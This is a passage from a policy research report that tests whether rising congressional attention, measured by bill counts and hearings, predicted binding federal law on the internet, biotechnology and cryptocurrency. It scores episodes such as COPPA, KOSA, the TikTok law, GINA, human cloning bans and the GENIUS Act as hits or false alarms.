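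Benkler's figures never fall in this period, so there is no peak to score. The nearest thing to one is the jump from 66 bills to 275 in 1997–98. It counts as a hit whether measured from 1997 or from the end of 1998. COPPA and the DMCA followed within 24 months of the 1997 start. Both came before the end of 1998, but in November 1999 Congress passed a law against registering other people's trademarks as domain names. The tax act doesn't count either way because it restrained the states and put no duties on companies.

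Bill counts gave little advance warning of the Communications Decency Act. The previous Congress had only 34 internet bills, mostly about schools and libraries, and the count rose to 66 in the same Congress that passed the law.

### General privacy law

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked Congress for a general privacy law in testimony in July 1999, according to its *Proposed U.S. Privacy Legislation*. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Privacy* found more than 30 bills in 1999–2000 that dealt with internet privacy at least in part. Buchalter's *The Digital Age and Data Privacy*, which covered privacy of every kind, found almost 50 with a privacy issue in the title. The only internet privacy measures that passed were amendments to two spending bills, and those covered federal websites. Many members of Congress, and the Clinton administration, preferred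 to let the industry regulate itself. As of October 2003, there was still no law on the information practices of commercial websites in general, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

Interest picked up again after 2018, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Digiday's *Circling closer to a federal privacy law* counted seven privacy bills in the following year, none of which passed, and described more than a year of committee hearings on what a law should contain.

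More recent counts come from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which tracks federal bills:

- The Washington Times (2022) cited an IAPP count of at least 30 between January 2021 and February 2022.
- ISMS.online's *2023 a Busy Year for U.S. Privacy Law* gave 27 for 2023.
- Cedar Republican's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article written for a compliance company, gives 49 between January 2025 and September 2026.

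The last figure counts matching House and Senate bills as one proposal, and the earlier ones may not, but all three come to a little over two a month. This suggests that members have been filing privacy bills at about the same rate for years, and a forecaster can't infer from a steady rate that anything is about to change.

Committee action was more informative, though it also produced false alarms. In February 2022 the Washington Times reported that privacy legislation had lost momentum. Five months later the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. This was the closest Congress had come to passing such a law, but the bill never got a floor vote. The chairs of the House and Senate commerce committees introduced a similar bill in 2024, but it also made no headway, according to Paul Hastings' *US Privacy Update Where Things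 Stand at the Start of Q2 2025* (2025).

House Republicans wrote the current version, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. It would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes a June hearing at which members of both parties agreed it was friendly to business but differed on whether that was good. Two Republicans also questioned how it would handle consent. The country still had no general privacy law in late October 2026.

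Of the 49 proposals on the IAPP's list, two had become law by September 2026. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images, and the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act limits the sale of information about people who have applied for a mortgage. Either act would have made a January 2025 prediction that Congress would pass "a privacy law" correct, though neither is anything like the law that EPIC wanted in 1999.

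### Section 230 and children's safety

Congress has directly narrowed Section 230 once, in a 2018 law known as FOSTA that removed some of the section's protection for content related to sex trafficking. Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, had introduced the bill twelve months earlier, after a long Senate investigation of the classified advertising site Backpage.

Interest in changing Section 230 then became much broader. In June 2019 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed giving platforms immunity only if the FTC certified that their moderation was politically unbiased, a condition that Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes as difficult to satisfy. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, counted seven bills on Section 230 between January and mid-March 2021. By that summer, House Republicans had released a package of 32 bills on large technology companies. But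 none of the Section 230 bills discussed in Steptoe's *Section 230 Major Legislation and Its Future in 2021* (2021) had received a hearing or markup. Counting bills and hearings separately would have helped a forecaster a good deal in this case.

After 2021, members of Congress moved on from Section 230 to antitrust, TikTok, AI and privacy. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2025), in *What Has Congress Been Doing on Section 230?*, describe this lull and then a revival, with ten proposals in the first few months of 2025. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* also includes bills that would affect platforms' liability without amending Section 230, so its total depends on how broadly its editors define the subject. There is no consistent yearly series to compare with the 2021 figures.

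PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that children's online safety became the Senate's main digital policy issue after the 2024 privacy bill stalled. Almost 40 percent of the IAPP's 49 proposals concern children or education.

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has gone furthest in the Senate. It would give platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. Senators introduced it in February 2022, and the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House never voted on it, so the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported unanimous committee approval on August 5, 2026.

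The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds it needed. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill combines 12 earlier ones and requires "reasonable policies" against listed harms, which KOSA's supporters consider too weak. It also covers parental controls for AI chatbots.

By October 9 neither bill had become law. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Members in both chambers called the duty of care a red line. Some still hoped for a combined package after the election. Both bills will expire if Congress hasn't passed them by January 3, 2027.

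KOSA is a useful warning about strong signals, because more than two years after the 91–3 vote there was still no law.

### The TikTok law

On March 5, 2024, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill to force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app. If ByteDance refused, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop TikTok. Two days later the Energy and Commerce Committee held a closed hearing and approved the bill 50 to 0. The House passed it on March 13 by 352 votes to 65. The Senate didn't act on it, so in April the House attached a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. President Biden signed the package on April 24, seven weeks after the bill was introduced.

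Anyone tracking TikTok as a subject had much earlier warning of the law than those seven weeks, which were nearly a miss for anyone tracking bill numbers. Hawley held a hearing on Chinese access to Americans' data in November 2019. Congress banned the app from federal devices in December 2022, again inside a spending act. In March 2023, 13 months before the law, the Energy and Commerce Committee questioned TikTok's chief executive for about five hours, and senators introduced a bill that would have let the Commerce Department restrict foreign technology.

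The law probably counts as a hit for a series that tracks attention to TikTok. But no published count confirms that attention peaked in 2023, and the scoring rule was meant to prevent choosing that hearing after the fact. A general count of internet bills might have shown nothing unusual. A forecaster would have needed to know in advance that TikTok was worth counting separately.

### Scores

| Episode | Evidence of attention | Binding law within 24 months | Score |
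|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | 34 bills in 1993–94, few on regulation | Yes | Probable miss |
| Internet bills, 1997–98 | Fourfold rise | COPPA, DMCA and others | Hit |
| General privacy, 1999–2000 | More than 30 bills | No | False alarm |
| General privacy, 2021–22 | At least 30 bills by February 2022; committee approval | No | False alarm |
| Section 230, 2019–21 | Partial counts only | No | False alarm |
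| TikTok, 2023 | Hearings and bills, no series | Yes | Probable hit |
| General privacy, 2025–26 | 49 proposals of all kinds | Not yet | Open |

The table leaves out FOSTA and the children's bills because we have no count of attention to them from which to pick a peak year. Its results also depend on how narrowly "the same technology" is defined. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that makes online marketplaces verify the identity of large sellers. If the technology is the internet as a whole, the false alarms of 2021 and 2022 count as hits because of that law, even though it was neither a general privacy law nor a change to Section 230.

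### Why the early bills did better

The overall decline in lawmaking explains only part of the difference. The 2023–24 Congress passed about 40 percent fewer laws than a typical Congress of the 1990s, but no Congress has ever passed a general privacy law.

Polarization is a fairly good explanation for Section 230 but a weaker one for privacy. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that Democrats mostly complain that platforms leave harmful content up, while Republicans complain that they take conservative opinions down. Both parties file bills to change Section 230, so the count rises without any agreement on what to do. On privacy, however, Fazlioglu, in *Negotiating privacy*, found 18 bills with support from both parties in 2021–22 alone. Congress also passed privacy law amid partisan conflict in the 1990s. On October 8, 1998, the House voted to open an impeachment inquiry into President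 Clinton, and 13 days later he signed the spending act that contained COPPA.

Industry opposition also matters. FOSTA advanced after the main trade group for internet companies dropped its opposition in late 2017, in return for changes to the text. Technology companies have fought KOSA, although free speech groups have too. But TikTok lobbied hard and lost, perhaps because it was one foreign-owned company whose American rivals stood to gain. And the SECURE Data Act, which both parties consider friendly to business, is no closer to passing than the stricter bills were.

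Disputes over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law, explain more of the privacy record. In 1998 there was very little state internet law to override. Now 22 states have privacy laws. Companies want one national rule to replace them, but members of Congress from states with strong laws don't want to give them up. In 2022 Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that the privacy bill would weaken California's protections, and it never reached the floor. Internet News' *Data Breaches And Congress* describes two earlier Senate bills on data breaches, from 2005–06, that would also have overridden state law. Each failure gives the states more time to legislate, which makes the next federal bill harder to pass.

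The KIDS Act comes closest to a test. In March 2026 the committee approved it on a party-line vote. The committee's leaders then changed the text so that states could keep stricter laws, its senior Democrat came to support the bill, and the House passed it with two-thirds support. The compromise also added privacy protections for minors, so the change on preemption may not fully explain the added support. It did not settle the dispute with the Senate over the duty of care.

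Whether a bill promotes or restricts the industry only partly explains whether it passes. Section 230, the tax act and half of the DMCA protected internet companies, and most later bills would restrict them, but COPPA, FOSTA and the TikTok law are restrictions that passed. Each of these three has a narrow target: data about young children, sex trafficking, or apps controlled by a foreign adversary. A general privacy law would affect almost every company that keeps customer records, so many more groups have a reason to oppose some part of it.

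That may be the best single explanation, though it is easy to call a law narrow once it has passed. The DMCA was broad but became law because copyright owners and internet providers each got something they wanted. KOSA and the KIDS Act are limited to minors but still have not passed, probably because a duty of care would regulate how the largest platforms design their products.

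## Biotechnology: attention and law since the 1970s

*Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate, 2006) uses congressional hearings to examine which committees took up biotechnology over 30 years. It comes closer than any other study to measuring legislative attention to a single new technology over a long period. There is no similar study of hearings on the internet.

Sheingate compared committees with broad and narrow jurisdictions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, covers health, communications, energy and consumer protection, while the Agriculture Committee works mostly on farming and food. Committees with broader jurisdictions were more active on biotechnology, though the effect varied widely even within one policy area. The conference version, *Structure and Opportunity* (2005), found the effect strongest in biomedical research, including stem cells, cloning and access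 to genetic information.

The number of hearings on a new technology therefore depends partly on how Congress has divided up its work, so it is risky to compare the total for AI with the total for biotechnology. It is safer to compare the number of hearings on a single technology over time.

The study explains hearings and doesn't test whether laws followed them. A companion article, *Promotion Versus Precaution* (Sheingate, 2006), uses hearings to trace how the United States came to promote genetically modified crops while treating stem cells and cloning with caution. It argues that institutions reinforce past policy choices. If so, some of the influence runs from policy to hearings, the reverse of what a leading indicator requires.

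### Recombinant DNA

In 1973, scientists working with recombinant DNA (genetic material made by joining pieces from different sources) began to worry that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were binding only on researchers it funded, but other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily.

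Congress became most active after that. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Johnson, 1982), lists the hearings on recombinant DNA with their dates. Adding up the hearing days gives a short time series of congressional attention.

| Year | Days of hearings on recombinant DNA |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 1 |
| 1976 | 1 |
| 1977 | 19 |
| 1978 | 1 |
| 1979 | 0 |
| 1980 | 1 |

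Four committees, two in each chamber, shared the 19 days in 1977. Members also filed many bills, although the counts differ. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, counted 12 bills to regulate the research in the 1977–78 Congress (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists 16 measures but describes 14 as unique. Some of the 16 would only have set up a commission to study the issue, which may explain most of the difference.

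The most important bill came from the Carter administration. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced it on April 1, 1977, and a Senate committee reported it in July. Two House committees reported a different bill the following spring. Neither bill reached the floor, even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House.

One reason is that scientists changed their minds about the danger. By April 1977 several of the people behind the guidelines had concluded they had greatly overestimated it, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. At a conference that June, 137 scientists signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Fredrickson recalled that legislators' enthusiasm declined steadily through 1977 and 1978 as scientific organizations lobbied them.

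The two chambers also disagreed about preemption, much as Congress would decades later over privacy. Maryland, New York and several towns had passed their own rules, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had persuaded Harvard and MIT to suspend some experiments while a citizens' board studied the risks. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the House bill had a strong clause overriding local rules. The Senate bill did not, because Kennedy wanted to let local governments be stricter.

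Meanwhile, a new law seemed less necessary. In May 1977 a committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a new statute could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. But when NIH issued revised guidelines in December 1978, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, moved to have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other regulators extend them to private laboratories under their existing powers. Fredrickson described this as a way to explore "an alternative to a new law".

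The 1977 peak is a clear false alarm under the 24-month rule. Three and a half years after Califano's move, Johnson reported that Congress had still passed no law directly regulating the research. The rise in attention did not predict the NIH guidelines either, because they came first. Spivak and colleagues think the guidelines probably caused the rise, since some members of Congress found them too weak and critics objected that NIH had written them with too little public input.

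### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell engineered crops and microbes, and the question of a new law came up again. *How the Biden Administration Can Accelerate Prosperity by Fixing Agricultural-Biotech Regulations* (2021), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes more than a decade of public debate, including several years of congressional hearings. The debate ended in a White House policy statement, the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology.

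The framework rested on the view that existing laws were mostly good enough. The FDA would review food and drugs, the EPA would review pesticides and many engineered microbes, and the Department of Agriculture would review plants that might become pests. The agencies had a coordinating committee, but Hoffmann (1989) notes in *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution* that it was purely advisory and weaker than a board proposed earlier.

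These arrangements had large practical effects that a count of new statutes would miss. *Biotech Matters* (2024), from the national security think tank CNAS, credits the framework with helping engineered crops reach the market quickly, while engineered microbes and livestock followed more slowly. A forecaster in 1977 would have been right to expect federal regulation of genetic engineering but wrong to expect it from Congress.

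### Human cloning

In February 1997, British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Ian Wilmut, who led the team, testified before a Senate subcommittee the next month.

Spivak and colleagues list no separate bills about cloning from 1995–96 and ten from 1997–98. None of the ten became law. Seven would have prohibited human cloning, two would only have cut off federal funding, and one would have created a bioethics commission.

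Their list also includes nine spending bills that contain the Dickey-Wicker Amendment. Since January 1996, a year before Dolly the sheep was announced, the amendment has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones. A tracker that included these bills would show Congress passing cloning legislation year after year. But the amendment restricts only federal funding, so it doesn't bind private laboratories.

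Leaders of both parties supported some kind of ban but disagreed about its scope. The Republican bills would have banned all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for research, while the Democratic bills would have banned only the cloning of babies. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), an advocacy group, when Senate Republicans tried to bring up their bill in 1998, they got 42 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and nobody then tried to pass the Democratic one.

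Attention rose again in the winter of 2000–01, when two teams said they would try to clone a human being. Members of Congress introduced the main bill to ban human cloning on July 16, 2001 (U.S. Congress, *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*). The House passed it 15 days later by 265 votes to 162, and it was on the Senate's calendar by August 3. In November a Massachusetts company announced that it had cloned human embryos (Johnson, 2001, in *Human Cloning*). In February 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) expected a Senate debate in April, but the Senate never passed a ban. The House approved another in February 2003, by 241 votes to 155, and the Senate didn't act on that either. Members reintroduced bans in every Congress until 2015.

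Both rises in attention were false alarms. They were unusually easy to mistake for real signals, because a forecaster who asked members of Congress whether they wanted to ban human cloning would have found overwhelming support. But no single text had a majority (or, in the Senate, sixty votes). Spivak and colleagues list the disagreement over research cloning among the likely reasons for the failure, along with a lack of demand for cloning and a general dislike of regulation.

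Keyword counts can also mislead about legislative attention to embryo research. Between 1978 and 1982, members of Congress introduced 32 measures that mentioned in vitro fertilization or a synonym, but 30 of them were about abortion. Congress did pass a law in 1992 requiring fertility clinics to report their success rates, but Spivak and colleagues could not identify a distinct event that prompted it.

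Another law came almost without warning. In 2015 scientists reported editing the genes of human embryos. That December, Congress used a spending act to stop the FDA from considering applications to make genetic changes that a patient's children would inherit. The provision binds only the agency, but it is in effect a ban because doctors can't lawfully try such a treatment without the FDA's permission. It cut short a national debate that the National Academies had just begun to organize.

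### Genetic discrimination

The history of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) is almost the reverse of cloning's. GINA became law after more than twelve years, even though no event like the cloning of Dolly the sheep prompted it and its supporters could document few cases of the harm it was meant to prevent. They argued that people would avoid genetic tests if they feared that an insurer or employer might use the results against them.

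Representative Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat trained in microbiology, introduced the first version of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) on December 7, 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Discrimination* (2008) dates the earliest bills on the subject to the previous Congress. The table covers the later history, mostly from the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*.

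| Congress | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Five bills, including Slaughter's | Died |
| 1997–98 | House and Senate versions reintroduced | Died |
| 1999–2000 | House version extended to employers | Died |
| 2001–02 | First House hearing | Died |
| 2003–04 | Senate passed it 95–0 | Died in the House |
| 2005–06 | Senate passed it 98–0 | Died in the House |
| 2007–08 | House passed it 420–3, Senate 95–0 | Signed May 21, 2008 |

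Slaughter had thought the bill simple and uncontroversial, and "could hardly have imagined" waiting six years for a House hearing. An analyst who predicted when she introduced it that it would become law within 24 months, and renewed the prediction each time it expired, would have recorded six false alarms before the law passed in the seventh window.

Even very strong signals of support in Congress came far too early to indicate when a law would pass. The Senate first voted unanimously for a genetic nondiscrimination bill in October 2003, 55 months before the President signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. By July 2004 the House version had 237 cosponsors (Schoonmaker and Williams, *Genetic Testing*, 2004), 19 more than a majority, but the House did not vote on it.

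Republican control of the House was probably the obstacle. Employers, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill, and the majority kept it in committee although President Bush supported it. After Democrats took control in January 2007, three committees approved the bill, and the House passed it by the end of April. According to the Congressional Research Service, the arguments on each side had hardly changed since the first bills. A forecaster would have learned more from the 2006 election than from another year of counting bills and cosponsors.

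Forecasts over a short window can still be good, as long as nobody takes a low probability of a law in this Congress to mean a low probability of ever having one. One law in seven Congresses is a rate of about 14 percent per Congress. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one law in seven Congresses is 1 − (6/7)⁷, or about 66 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because the rate comes from a subject that did eventually get a law.

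The score for the first years also depends on what counts as a law on genetic discrimination. In August 1996, eight months after Slaughter's first bill, Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a broad law on health insurance. The Congressional Research Service (2008) calls it the first federal law to address genetic discrimination specifically. HIPAA left large gaps, including in insurance that people buy for themselves.

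### Food labels and Vermont

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to require labels on genetically modified food since 1999, but they had no success until the states acted. In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels from July 1, 2016, and food companies faced the prospect of different labels in different states.

The industry preferred a federal law that would block state requirements and leave labeling voluntary. The House passed such a bill in July 2015 by 275 votes to 150. A similar proposal failed in the Senate in March 2016, with Vermont's deadline less than four months away. Senators Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then negotiated a compromise that would override state labeling laws but require companies to disclose genetically engineered ingredients through text, a symbol or a scannable digital code. President Obama signed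 the compromise into law on July 29, 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

The law displaced state regulation and imposed a national duty, so a coder would have to answer yes to two of the questions about a bill's direction. It also shows that state laws can help a federal bill as well as block it, as they did with privacy. Vermont's law gave companies that had opposed any mandatory label a reason to accept a weaker one, and its start date gave them a deadline. For a forecaster in 2015, that date would have been a better guide than the number of labeling bills in Congress.

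### The BIOSECURE Act

The newest federal biotechnology law is mainly about China. The BIOSECURE Act stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from contracting with firms that would use such equipment or services to carry out the contract. The first version dates from the 2023–24 Congress (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The House passed it in September 2024 by 306 votes to 81, but the Senate never did, partly because of concerns that the targeted companies would have too little chance to defend themselves. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense act instead, but it had been left out by December 2024 (Serebrov, 2024).

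A year later, negotiators put a revised version of the BIOSECURE Act into the next defense act. Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) dates the final text to December 7, 2025. The House approved the defense act three days later by 312 votes to 112 (McGuireWoods Consulting, *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025), and President Trump signed it on December 18 (Arnold & Porter, *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States*, 2025). The provision is Section 851, "Prohibition on Contracting with Certain Biotechnology Providers". A tracker that followed only the original bill's number would have missed it, as would a search of the defense act's section titles for "BIOSECURE".

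The BIOSECURE Act became law about two years after the first bill, right at the edge of the window. Whether it is binding regulation is also a close call, since a company can avoid it by giving up federal business. Morrison Foerster expects few to do so because they would lose too much money. The restrictions also don't take effect immediately (The National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act* (2026)).

Attention to biotechnology has continued since then. A House Science subcommittee scheduled a hearing on biosecurity for September 16, 2026, and a bipartisan bill would set safety standards for companies that sell synthetic genetic material. But members of the House's biotechnology caucus said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1, a political data service. For a question about 2026, their statement is stronger evidence than the hearing.

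### Scores

| Episode | Evidence of attention | Binding law within 24 months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1977 | 19 days of hearings, up from 1 | No | False alarm |
| Cloning, 1997–98 | Ten separate bills, up from none | No | False alarm |
| Cloning, 2001 | New bills and a House vote, no series | No | False alarm |
| Genetic discrimination, 1995–96 | Five bills | Only HIPAA | False alarm, or a hit if HIPAA counts |
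| Genetic discrimination, 2003–04 | 95–0 Senate vote, 237 House cosponsors | No | False alarm |
| Genetic discrimination, 2007 | Approval by three House committees | Yes | Hit |
| Food labels, 2014–16 | No count | Yes | Not scored |
| BIOSECURE, 2024 | Bills and a House vote, no series | Yes, through federal contracts | Probable hit |

Only the recombinant DNA series has a peak identified from several years of attention figures. The other rows are based on bills and votes, and the three on genetic discrimination follow a single proposal, so they aren't independent tests. Even so, attention has a worse record as a predictor of law for biotechnology than for the internet. The two largest measured jumps in attention, in 1977 and 1997–98, both ended without a binding law.

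### Regulation without a new statute

The scores would look different if agency action counted as regulation. No one seems to have calculated what share of biotechnology regulation came from agencies using existing powers, and the answer depends on what is counted. This history covers six subjects: laboratory research, the approval of products, cloning, genetic discrimination, food labels and foreign suppliers. Agencies handled the first two without a new statute. They arguably handled cloning too, which would bring the share to half, because the FDA announced in 1998 that existing law required its permission to clone a human being.

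Counting subjects equally understates the agencies' role. Nearly all the safety reviews that an engineered crop, drug or microbe must pass before sale rest on older, general laws about food, medicines, pesticides, plant pests and chemicals. Congress wrote new statutes mostly for questions those laws didn't cover, such as whether an employer may use a genetic test. Even on those questions, the executive branch sometimes acted first. An executive order barred genetic discrimination against federal employees in 2000, eight years before Congress passed GINA.

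## Cryptocurrency: attention and law since 2013

The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency* (2023) describes cryptocurrencies as digital financial instruments that people exchange on public blockchains, a kind of shared ledger, without a bank or other intermediary. Federal agencies also used old laws to regulate them, but couldn't agree on what they were. Bucher's *Imagined Crypto* (2024) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated them as securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) as commodities, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as property. The Senate held its first hearings on cryptocurrency in 2013, and senators were still asking witnesses for a definition years later. Congress didn't create a regulatory system for any part of the industry until July 2025.

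### Counting crypto hearings and bills

No one seems to have published a continuous series of crypto hearings or bills. The closest thing for bills is a count that Forbes updated occasionally. Other sites repeated it in pieces such as *Congress Has Now Introduced 32 Crypto And Blockchain Bills* (Rep. Sylvia Garcia, 2020), *Congressional Members Have Proposed 35 Crypto Policy-Related Bills* (Edwards, 2021), and *Congress Has Introduced 50 Digital Asset Bills* (Future Nexus, 2022). For hearings, CoinDesk (2021) gives a figure for one month, and the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, gives one for a full year.

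| Congress | Period counted | What adds one to the count | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | To late April 2020 | A crypto or blockchain bill | 32 | Rep. Sylvia Garcia |
| 2021–22 | 2021 | A bill on crypto, central bank digital currency or blockchain | 35 | Edwards |
| 2021–22 | To May 20, 2022 | A bill affecting the crypto and blockchain industry | 50 | Future Nexus |
| 2021–22 | June 2021 | A hearing directly tied to crypto | 4 | CoinDesk |
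| 2021–22 | 2022 | A federal hearing related to crypto or blockchain | At least 15 | Crypto Council for Innovation |

The counts of 32 and 50 end at nearly the same point in a Congress, so they can be fairly compared. The increase was 56 percent in two years.

Other totals depend heavily on what is counted. CryptoSlate's *US Congress introduces record number of crypto related bills* gives both "over 80" and "over 50" for the same Congress. Bucher found 165 bills, laws, amendments and resolutions that mentioned digital assets, spread across 19 House committees and 9 Senate committees. Cap Hill Crypto's *Legislative Tracker* (2024), which covers the 2023–24 Congress, includes a House resolution supporting nuclear energy, because the resolution mentions digital assets in passing. No comparable totals exist for 2013 to 2018 or for the years since 2022, a serious gap because the main law passed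 in 2025.

The two peaks in attention usually reported, in 2019 and 2022, are both less clear than they look. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency for its users, and the article on Garcia's site partly credits Libra for the 32 bills. But Baker's *Crypto and Congress* had already listed more than a dozen bills from the first three months of 2019. If the two lists are comparable, members filed over four bills a month before April 2019 and about one and a half a month in the year after that. The count therefore doesn't show a surge after the announcement, but Libra may still have prompted some of the later bills, since members always file more early in a Congress.

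Libra had a visible effect on hearings. Bucher describes a Senate Banking Committee hearing in July 2019 on rules for digital currencies in general. Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, mentioned no digital asset except Libra in his opening statement.

The second peak is 2022, the year FTX, then the third-largest crypto exchange, filed for bankruptcy in November. The Crypto Council for Innovation links only two of that year's 15 hearings to the collapse. Attention was already high before the collapse. CoinDesk's *State of Crypto* (2021) previewed three hearings on a single day in July 2021, which, added to four in June, makes seven in two months. No count rules out that 2021 was the busier year. The collapse probably changed what members talked about more than how often they talked about crypto.

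### The tax provision of 2021

The first binding provision came with very little warning. In early August 2021, senators amended a large infrastructure bill to require crypto brokers to report customers' transactions to the IRS. The extra tax revenue would help pay for the bill, which President Biden signed on November 15.

Congress held at least seven crypto hearings in the two months before the infrastructure act's crypto section appeared, but there is no sign that tax reporting was a main subject. One was about central bank digital currencies, and the Senate Banking Committee called another "Cryptocurrencies: What are they good for?" SIFMA's *Joint Economic Committee Crypto Hearing* covers a November session, held after the act had passed, at which a witness complained that its crypto language was rushed.

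Attention to tax reporting seems to have grown afterwards. In February 2022, Akin Gump's *Cryptocurrency Congressional Activity Watch* described Congress as recently "particularly focused" on transaction reporting and crypto mining.

Congress later undid part of the provision by repealing an IRS rule that would have applied the reporting duty to decentralized finance, in which people trade through software instead of a company that holds their money. President Trump signed the resolution in April 2025.

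### From the first drafts to GENIUS

A stablecoin is a digital asset that its issuer must redeem for a fixed value, usually one dollar. In December 2020 Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the STABLE Act, which would have required stablecoin issuers to get bank charters. Davis Polk, a law firm, lists several more proposals from 2022. Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, published a draft in April and introduced it as a bill in December. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican who later sponsored the GENIUS Act, proposed another. Davis Polk correctly expected these bills to provide "building blocks" for later laws even if they failed.

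Progress was slow at first. Blockworks' *Crypto Industry Takes Stock After a Busy Month on the Hill* describes a House hearing in spring 2023 on a Republican stablecoin draft. Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed the draft. The article's main conclusion was that a law would probably take longer than the industry had hoped.

House Republicans also worked on market structure, meaning the rules for trading cryptocurrencies and the division of power between the SEC and the CFTC. FXStreet's *US crypto's future could fall on these four digital asset bills* (2023) dates their main bill, FIT21, to July 20, 2023. The House passed it in May 2024 by 279 votes to 136, but the Senate never voted on it. Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, note that most House Democrats followed the Biden administration in rejecting crypto-friendly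 legislation in 2024.

Hagerty introduced the first version of the GENIUS Act on February 4, 2025. That day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, held a press conference with the chairs of the main committees (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, *Congress Crypto Updates*, 2025). In May the Senate voted 66 to 32 to take up the bill (Congress Docket, *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582*, 2025), and it later passed the bill 68 to 30 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery). Republicans held only 53 seats, so at least 15 of the votes for passage came from senators outside the party. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for the bill, and President Trump signed it on July 18.

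| Starting point | Date | Time until GENIUS became law |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate hearings on crypto | November 2013 | 11 years 8 months |
| Libra hearings | July 2019 | 6 years |
| Tlaib's stablecoin bill | December 2020 | 4 years 7 months |
| Toomey's stablecoin draft | April 2022 | 3 years 3 months |
| FTX's bankruptcy | November 2022 | 2 years 8 months |
| First version of GENIUS | February 2025 | 5 months |

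### What changed between 2022 and 2025

At least one law firm used legislative attention to forecast a law. King & Spalding's *Congress's Crypto Crash Course* (May 2022) inferred from a year of hearings and bills that Congress was moving "slowly but surely" towards an overarching framework for issuing and trading cryptocurrency. No such law passed in the next 24 months, and the United States still has no general framework more than four years later. The GENIUS Act, which came 38 months after the forecast, covers only stablecoins.

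A forecast from December 2024 did much better. In *What's Next for Digital Asset Legislation?*, Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2024) expected the next Congress to build on existing bills, with some significant changes because Republicans would control both chambers. They based this on an election result and the text of earlier bills, without counting bills or hearings.

The volume of attention is the weakest explanation for the change. Attention could have risen again after 2022, since the counts are missing, but it was already high in 2021 and 2022 and no stablecoin law passed.

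Crypto companies already wanted a federal law, so the industry's position doesn't explain much either. Jeremy Allaire, head of the stablecoin company Circle, asked the Senate Banking Committee for a comprehensive framework in 2019, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was active in Congress before his company failed.

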